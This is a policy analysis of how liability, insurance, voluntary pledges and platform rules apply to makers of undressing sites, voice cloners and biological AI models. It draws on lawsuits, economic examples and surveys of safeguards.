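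### San Francisco against the undressing sites

In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the world's most-visited undressing sites, and later added more. He sued under laws against deepfake pornography, the sharing of intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material, and under California's Unfair Competition Law. Chiu told Indicator that victims had almost no legal recourse because it was nearly impossible to work out which site had made an image. The city didn't have to trace any particular image to a site, because it was suing over the business itself.

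Briver LLC, a New Mexico company behind two of the sites, settled first. It agreed to pay $100,000 and never operate such a site again, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025). A second defendant, Richard Tang, argued that Section 230 protected him, according to *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* (Particle.news). He later settled too, so the case produced no ruling on that defense.

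By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit, and 11 of the original sites had shut down, at least in California. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that Chiu expected default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three companies. One was Itai Tech, which Ofcom had already fined in Britain. The city was still trying to find and serve another defendant, Gaofan Xu.

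A default judgment for money may be worth very little, because two of the three companies have Estonian corporate names and courts in one country generally won't collect penalties for another country's government. The court order that comes with the judgment can be more useful. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that a default win could produce orders affecting domain registrars (which sell and manage web addresses), web hosts and payment processors, and that these would close the sites even if their owners never appeared in court. Some registrars helped the city without waiting for an order.

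The suit reduced the supply of tools mostly by cutting off services, not by making owners pay. A city legal department took 18 months to close 11 sites, and Indicator's December audit found most of the largest undressing sites still open.

Large companies can sue too, though they have their own interests to protect. Meta announced in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) that it had sued the maker of CrushAI, Joy Timeline HK Limited, in Hong Kong, where the company is registered. Suing there avoids the problem of enforcing an American judgment abroad. But Meta sued over advertisements on its own platforms, so even a victory wouldn't compensate the people in the pictures. Nobody seems to have reported a result.

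### The voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. In 2019 and 2020, anonymous customers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired them to record scripts, paying Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. When the actors asked how the recordings would be used, Lehrman's customer promised they were for "research purposes only", and Sage's said they were for internal tests. Years later, the two heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman.

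According to their complaint, the customers worked for Lovo, and one of them was a co-founder. Lovo, one of the six voice-cloning firms that Consumer Reports later tested, was selling clones of the two voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The company replied that it had permission and that sales were negligible.

In deciding whether *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* could proceed, the judge dismissed most of the federal trademark and copyright claims (Oetken, 2025). Copyright protects a particular recording, and a clone that says new words in the same voice doesn't copy one. One copyright claim survived because Lovo had allegedly used an original recording in its own marketing. The judge also allowed claims under New York's consumer-protection and contract law, and under the state's civil rights law, which restricts commercial use of a person's identity without consent. The law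 firm Fredrikson notes that New York had recently added a provision on digital replicas, which the court thought could plausibly cover voice clones.

The Lovo ruling is promising for anyone whose voice a company copies, although it came from a trial court and decided only that the claims could continue. It is less helpful to people harmed by a toolmaker's customers. Lovo had allegedly obtained the recordings, made the clones and sold them itself, so the court didn't have to decide whether a toolmaker is liable for someone else's misuse.

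The voice actors suing Lovo may never collect anything. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets and closes it, on 27 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the judge paused the lawsuit the next day. Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, a figure too small to include much for the actors' claims. The Miami Herald noted that the court listed the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors usually get little or nothing.

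Even if the whole $245,224 were available, each person's share would be small. The actors had sued on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission, and the company boasted of having used thousands of voices. Split among 1,000 people, the money would come to about $245 each before lawyers' fees, less than Lovo had paid Sage for the original recording.

### When the maker can't pay

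The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in a 1986 paper on what he called the judgment-proof problem. A company can't lose more than it owns, so if the harm it might cause is much larger than its assets, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a firm has $2 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $500,000 would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million, so the precaution is worthwhile for society, and Hand's test would require it. But the firm can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000, far less than the precaution would cost.

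| Firm's assets | Expected loss if it skips the precaution | Does it pay $500,000 to avoid that? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000 | No |
| $20 million | $200,000 | No |
| $50 million | $500,000 | Breaks even |
| $100 million or more | $1 million | Yes |

A firm in this example needs at least $50 million for liability alone to make it careful. Most makers of narrow tools have far less, and a firm that expects trouble can pay its profits out to the owners before anyone sues. Larger penalties don't help when a firm can't pay even a small fine. Many universities have large endowments, so liability may deter a university lab with a useful protein model far more than it deters an undressing site.

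### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the firm to buy insurance before it offers the tool, as it requires drivers to. Suppose the firm must have $60 million of cover. Without the precaution, the insurer expects to pay out 1 per cent of $60 million, so it must charge at least $600,000. With the precaution, the risk disappears and the premium falls to almost nothing. The firm saves about $600,000 by spending $500,000, so it takes the precaution.

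The required insurance cover has to be high enough that skipping the precaution costs the firm more than taking it. With $40 million of cover, the premium without the precaution would be about $400,000, and the firm would rather pay that than spend $500,000 on safety. In this case the requirement must exceed $50 million, but it does not need to match the full $100 million of possible harm.

The insurer must also be able to check that the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless firms the same, and the premium no longer rewards care. An insurer could test a hosted voice cloner by trying to clone a voice without consent, much as Consumer Reports did. It could do little to monitor a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

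Insurers might refuse to offer cover at all, partly because they don't know the odds of a claim. If the true probability could be anywhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the fair premium for $60 million of cover is somewhere between $60,000 and $6 million, and no insurer can sensibly choose a number. Better data might make voice fraud insurable, but there is no record of disasters from biological tools to learn from. The losses could also come all at once. Car accidents are spread evenly enough for premiums to cover claims, while a single pandemic could produce more claims than an insurer could pay. Insurers also don't generally cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the operator of an undressing site couldn't buy a policy for its main business.

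If insurance is compulsory and nobody sells it, the tool is in effect banned, even though no official decided to ban it. That would be no loss for undressing sites but a serious one for useful biological tools. Governments have dealt with this problem in other industries by sharing the risk. American nuclear plants must buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund, and federal law limits their total liability. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed to share the losses. A similar arrangement would keep biological tools available, but taxpayers would bear the worst of the risk, and premiums would again be too low to make developers careful.

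Even a firm that can get insurance may be unable to afford the choice it faces. In the example, it must spend at least $500,000 out of $2 million. If its tool is worth less than that to people, society is better off without it. A university group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay a premium, however valuable the model is to others.

### Free software and biological harm

Developers who publish models for free usually disclaim liability in the licence, as Kyutai does for Pocket TTS. The disclaimer binds the person who downloads the model, but not a woman whose voice that person copies, because she never agreed to it. She may still be unable to collect damages, since a volunteer on a model-sharing site may use a pseudonym and have no money. The EU's new directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business. A company that builds such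 software into a commercial product takes on the liability instead, and it is more likely to be traceable and able to pay.

After an outbreak, victims would first have to find out whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate, and scientists still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. If investigators established that someone had designed the pathogen, the victims would then have to identify which tool that person used, which may be impossible if it ran on a private computer. Finally, they would have to show that the tool made a difference, although the designer might have got the same result from another program or from published research.

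Courts have occasionally relaxed such requirements. In 1980 California's highest court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, sue its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made the pills each mother took. That worked because the pills were identical. Biological tools differ widely in what they can do, so a developer's share of downloads would be a poor measure of its share of the blame.

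Another difficulty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is that no one party has all the information. The AI developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project, and the laboratory controls the experiment. An infection can also cross borders, and it is then unclear which country's courts should hear the case or whose insurance should pay. Records would help with at least part of this. A hosted tool can log queries, and the new American screening policy will require DNA suppliers to keep records of orders.

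### Should liability be strict?

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a toolmaker was careless, which is difficult for outsiders who can't see how a company's filters work. Strict liability would also give a firm reason to count all the harm its tool might cause when deciding whether to release it, because the firm would have to pay for that harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to count it.

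The main objection to liability for useful tools is that makers might withdraw tools that do far more good than harm. The makers of a voice cloner or a protein model receive only a small part of its value, and the rest goes to patients, other scientists and the public. Paying for every misuse could therefore cost them more than they earn. The problem is worst for academics, who earn nothing from a published model. The misuse is also someone else's crime, which the maker may have had no practical way to prevent.

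Strict liability also gives firms with limited assets less reason to be careful than negligence does. Suppose the $500,000 precaution reduces the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent instead of to zero. Under strict liability, a careful firm still has a 0.2 per cent chance of losing its assets, so care saves it 0.8 per cent of what it owns. It will be careful only if it has at least $62.5 million. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing, so care saves the full 1 per cent and $50 million is enough. A small firm has far less than either amount, so neither rule would lead it to take the precaution.

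These objections mostly don't apply to tools built to abuse people. An undressing site's operator intends the harm, little value is lost if the site closes, and a victim shouldn't have to investigate its safeguards. Minnesota's law is harder to defend when applied to a general image editor. The editor's maker could be liable for a single nude that got past a good filter, whereas liability under the EU's ban depends on whether the safeguards were adequate. If the appeals court requires some degree of fault, Minnesota could amend the law to cover makers who knew their tool produced such images and failed to fix it.

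## Do small developers keep voluntary commitments?

Liability does little to deter a toolmaker with no money, and licensing needs an agency to run it. Voluntary commitments, in which developers publicly promise to take certain precautions, don't depend on the developer having money or on an agency. Several groups connected with narrow tools have made such promises. The small firms that signed seem to report on their progress at least as well as the large ones, but almost nobody checks whether the reports are true.

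| Commitment | Who signed | Who didn't | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-synthesis screening protocol, 2009 | Members of the IGSC, the industry's consortium | Most of the 700 or more known suppliers | Screen every order and customer | The consortium, once, on joining |
| Partnership on AI's synthetic media practices, 2023 | 18 organisations, including three startups | All six voice cloners that Consumer Reports tested | Label synthetic media and publish rules of use | Nobody |
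| Election deepfake accord, February 2024 | 27 technology companies, including ElevenLabs | The other five voice cloners in that test | Prevent, detect and label deceptive election content | Nobody |
| Protein designers' commitments, March 2024 | 186 scientists by April 2025 | Google DeepMind's researchers, at first | Assess software before release, and buy DNA only from suppliers that screen | Nobody |
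| Child-safety principles, April 2024 | 11 companies, including Civitai | Undressing sites | Keep AI tools from producing child sexual abuse material | The non-profit Thorn compares reports with promises but doesn't verify them |
| US pledges on sexual images, September 2024 | Six organisations, mostly large AI developers | xAI and every undressing site | Keep abusive images out of training data and test models | Nobody |

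### Protein designers and DNA suppliers

*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), the protein designers' statement, grew out of an AI safety summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. Signatories make ten commitments, including to evaluate their software for meaningful risks before releasing it, to limit the release if they can't resolve those risks, to report concerning research, and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

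The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the last two promises as obligations, but they are loose. Each signatory is to apply the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them", and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* notes that a scientist's signature doesn't mean their institution endorses the statement. The signatories also affirm that decisions about release start from openness. A lab that publishes a risky model can therefore say that it considered the risk and did not find it meaningful.

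The signatories include two Nobel laureates and scientists from the Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale, the organisations behind Evo 2 and ESM3. Both organisations left some viral data out of training for safety reasons, which fits the commitments. But careful labs are more likely to sign, so the statement may not have changed what they did. Google DeepMind's researchers were missing from the early list, and the company pointed to Google's own AI principles when GeekWire asked about this. Two Google DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025.

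DNA suppliers have a longer record of voluntary commitments. The five companies that founded the IGSC in 2009 made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes at the time, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. Members agreed to compare the complete sequence of every order with a database of regulated pathogens (ATUM, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*).

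Before joining the consortium, a supplier must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium doesn't retest members afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the American engineering-biology group EBRC. That may help explain why 12 of 13 members shipped the 1918 influenza order in the red-team test. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites expert estimates that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

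### Voice and image companies

Technology companies announced the election accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, less than a month after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* called the promises mostly symbolic and noted that experts had linked ElevenLabs, a signatory, to that call. ElevenLabs is the only voice-cloning specialist listed in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*.

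The companies could report what they had done by replying to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, contributing to an update on the accord's website, or answering a request from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85 per cent gave the senator some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the institute. On average, companies addressed 66.4 per cent of the eight commitments. ElevenLabs was one of six that responded all three times, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and LG AI Research.

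These figures measure what companies reported better than what they did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted each company's account as true. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and some of those may have done the work without reporting it.

In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, ElevenLabs lists its audio detector, blocked voices and account records as protections for elections. Consumer Reports later found that the site used a tick-box to check consent for voice cloning. This didn't break the accord, which protects candidates and voters, not everyone whose voice might be cloned.

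Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, has a broader set of recommendations. Its *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action* (2023) lists among the early supporters Synthesia and D-ID, which make videos of synthetic presenters, and the voice-cloning firm Respeecher. The recommendations ask toolmakers to explain the risks of their products, build in ways to mark synthetic media and publish rules of use. They ask the people who create the media, not the toolmakers, to explain how they got consent. A voice cloner could therefore follow the guidance and still let customers upload recordings of anyone's voice.

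Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* compares itself to "a constitution, not a set of laws" and rules out auditing or certifying anyone. Its one firm requirement was that each supporter write a case study, and all 18 did. Leibowicz and Cardona's (2025) review of those studies, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, recommends seeking consent even when a person's recordings are already public, but asks organisations only to consider outside verification for high-stakes uses.

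The American pledges on sexual images involved even fewer of the relevant companies. The White House (2024) named Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages used as training data. All six promised to keep sexual abuse images out of their datasets. All but Common Crawl also promised to test their models and, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", to remove nude images from training data. Anthropic had no image-generating model at the time. xAI didn't sign, and users later used its chatbot Grok to undress people in photos.

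Small firms played a larger part in the child-safety principles. The 11 signatories include Civitai (a model-sharing site), Invoke (image-generation software) and Metaphysic (AI video for film studios). All 11 agreed to report their progress. According to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic had been reporting every quarter, while Amazon, Google, Meta and the other larger companies first reported after a year.

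Their report also lists the gaps between what some of the companies promised and what they say they have done, which none of the other schemes does. But it relies on the companies' own statements, and finding no gap can mean little. Portnoff and Simpson found no gap in Civitai's handling of training data because Civitai doesn't train models. The risk on that site comes from models that users upload.

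### Epoch AI's survey of biological models

Most developers of biological tools have signed no voluntary commitments. A 2026 survey by Epoch AI gives the best picture of what they do. Epoch used language models to sift about 34,000 search results for papers on biological AI models released since September 2024, and found 1,196 models, most of them from universities.

Only 2.5 per cent had a documented risk assessment before release, and 3.2 per cent had a documented safeguard. The counts in this table are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

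| Group | Models with a documented safeguard | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models | 21 of 22 | 95% |
| All other models | 17 of 1,174 | 1.4% |
| Whole survey | 38 of 1,196 | 3.2% |

Epoch AI gives the figures of 95 and 1.4 per cent in a passage about 72 notable models, meaning those that came from prominent groups, appeared in leading journals or are widely used. But the 1.4 per cent can only refer to the whole survey. If all the frontier language models were notable, there were 50 other notable models, and 1.4 per cent of 50 is less than one. Epoch AI reports safeguards for 35 per cent of notable models, or about 25. Subtracting the frontier models with safeguards leaves about four of the other 50, or 8 per cent. Prominent biology labs therefore seem to do better than the rest, though still far worse than frontier developers.

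Epoch AI counted a precaution as a safeguard only if the paper described a concrete action, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data or blocking hazardous outputs. A statement that the benefits outweighed the risks didn't count. Staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, but a language model alone classified most of the AI tools as having none, so the survey probably missed a few. Epoch AI didn't assess whether the safeguards worked.

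Some developers may also have taken precautions without writing about them. Even if there were five undocumented safeguards for every documented one outside the frontier language models, the share would rise only from 1.4 to about 9 per cent, which would still leave a very large gap. Undocumented output filters and user checks are unlikely, because they need a host and only 3.8 per cent of the models are available solely through an API. Informal risk assessments are easier to miss, since a lab that discussed its model's dangers and found none might see no reason to mention it.

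A low rate of safeguards doesn't prove carelessness either. Many of these models do something harmless, such as predicting whether a drug will bind to a protein, and the protein designers promised to address only meaningful risks. The published figures don't show what share of the dangerous models have safeguards, which matters more. Epoch AI removed the information on safeguards from the public database and gives it only to people with a legitimate interest. Someone with access could compare signatories' models with similar models built by others, which would be the first real test of whether the 2024 commitments changed anything.

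### Reputation and revenue

Developers are most likely to keep pledges in a small professional community. The scientists who signed the protein commitments meet at the same conferences, review each other's papers and apply to many of the same funders. Developers usually release a model with a paper describing how they built it, so colleagues can see whether they took precautions. A lab would gain little by breaking its pledge, because universities don't earn money from misuse.

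DNA suppliers also have reputations to protect. Industry representatives told Hovde and colleagues that even a near miss could damage the whole industry if the public thought a supplier had contributed to it. Each company therefore has a reason to want its competitors to screen, but a cheap supplier has less reason to screen its own orders, because it can save the cost and still benefit from the industry's reputation.

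The operator of an undressing site has no reputation to protect and earns its money from the abuse. Keeping a promise to require consent would mean closing the business. No undressing site appears on any of the lists above, and a signature from one would give no assurance that it would keep the commitment.

Civitai was in between, a known company with venture capital investors, but with some business in AI models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that users could offer a reward, in a virtual currency bought with real money, for the best model of a particular person. At least one bounty was for a private individual with no significant public presence online. Civitai later signed the child-safety principles, but those didn't cover models of real adults, which stayed on the site for another year.

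### Funders, journals and model hosts

Organisations that developers depend on can make a promise compulsory without a new law. A research funder, for example, can write it into the terms of a grant. The Bio Funders Compact, which three funders launched in June 2024, commits them to review the biosecurity of projects before awarding money and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. Funders join voluntarily, but their grant holders must accept the reviews and checks. Slides from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in the National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), present the compact as an incentive for scientists to take more care.

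The promise to buy DNA from careful suppliers has gone furthest toward becoming a condition of funding. According to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a 2025 workshop that followed up the protein designers' commitments recommended actions for funders as well as scientists. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) proposed that federal grant contracts require scientists to use suppliers that had passed an outside assessment. NSTM-6, the screening policy of November 2026, now imposes a similar condition on federally funded life scientists. Those who signed the 2024 statement will soon risk losing their federal grants if they break their promise about DNA suppliers.

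Journals have done less. The protein designers suggested that journals could make DNA screening a condition of publication, and the NTI slides list agreement with publishers on how to release biological models as work still to be done. Most journals instead require authors to share their code and data. As an easy first step, journals could require every paper about a biological model to include a paragraph on misuse, even if it only explained why the authors saw no danger. Surveys like Epoch AI's would then involve far less guesswork. But authors can post papers online without a journal, so this requirement would mainly affect people who need journal publications for their careers.

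Sites that host code and models can remove a tool whether or not its maker has promised anything. In April 2024 GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, banned projects designed for or promoting the creation of nonconsensual sexual images. GitHub says it has acted against such projects but hasn't disclosed how many. The rule depends on a project's purpose, so a general face-swapping program can stay if there is nothing about pornography on its page.

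On 22 May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones, so its moderators don't have to judge what a model is for. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", not as keeping a promise. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site was about to lose its credit card payments that week. A similar site, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, though it called the measure temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

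Civitai's ban is the clearest evidence of enforcement by a host, but it also shows the limits of one host's rule. The company gave uploaders a short time before removing their models, and users organised on Discord to copy them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that thousands of the models reached Hugging Face this way. Hosts could prevent much of this by sharing digital fingerprints of removed files and blocking identical copies.

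A broken promise to customers can also have legal consequences. The FTC treats a false public statement about a product as deception, and has brought cases against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. A voice-cloning firm that advertises a consent check it doesn't perform could face a similar case. A vague pledge to support responsible AI would be much harder for the agency to challenge.

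### The case for promises and the case against

Supporters of voluntary measures can point to their speed. The protein designers published their commitments five months after their summit. The DNA suppliers agreed on their protocol in 2009, a year before the American government issued even voluntary guidance and 15 years before it made screening a condition of research funding.

Developers also know things that officials would have to learn. Testing how well a supplier screens is hard because experts disagree about which sequences count as dangerous. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how an IGSC working group built a prototype set of sequences for such tests. NIST, which now has to set national standards, can draw on that work.

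Voluntary screening can also make a law easier to pass, because companies that already screen orders tend to support one. Hovde and colleagues interviewed suppliers and their customers, and nearly all said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what level was good enough. Suppliers couldn't tell whether they were spending too much, and scientists couldn't predict which orders would be delayed. A legal standard would settle both questions. Suppliers could describe the problem this precisely only because they had been screening for years.

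The main criticism of voluntary commitments is that a company gets credit when it signs and faces no penalty if it does nothing afterwards. Soon after the election accord, the Brennan Center objected that the pledges were unenforceable and included no way to measure progress. Its later assessment confirmed the measurement problem, since companies reported such different things that outsiders couldn't compare them. Voluntary promises, including those in the White House Accord, can also give lawmakers a reason to delay legislation.

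The Brennan Center recommends that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of outside experts. Audits of voice-cloning tools need not cost much, because auditors could repeat the Consumer Reports test on every signatory every few months. Checking whether a lab has properly assessed a protein model would require specialists and far more time, so a fund for biological tools would have to focus on the few that could do serious harm.
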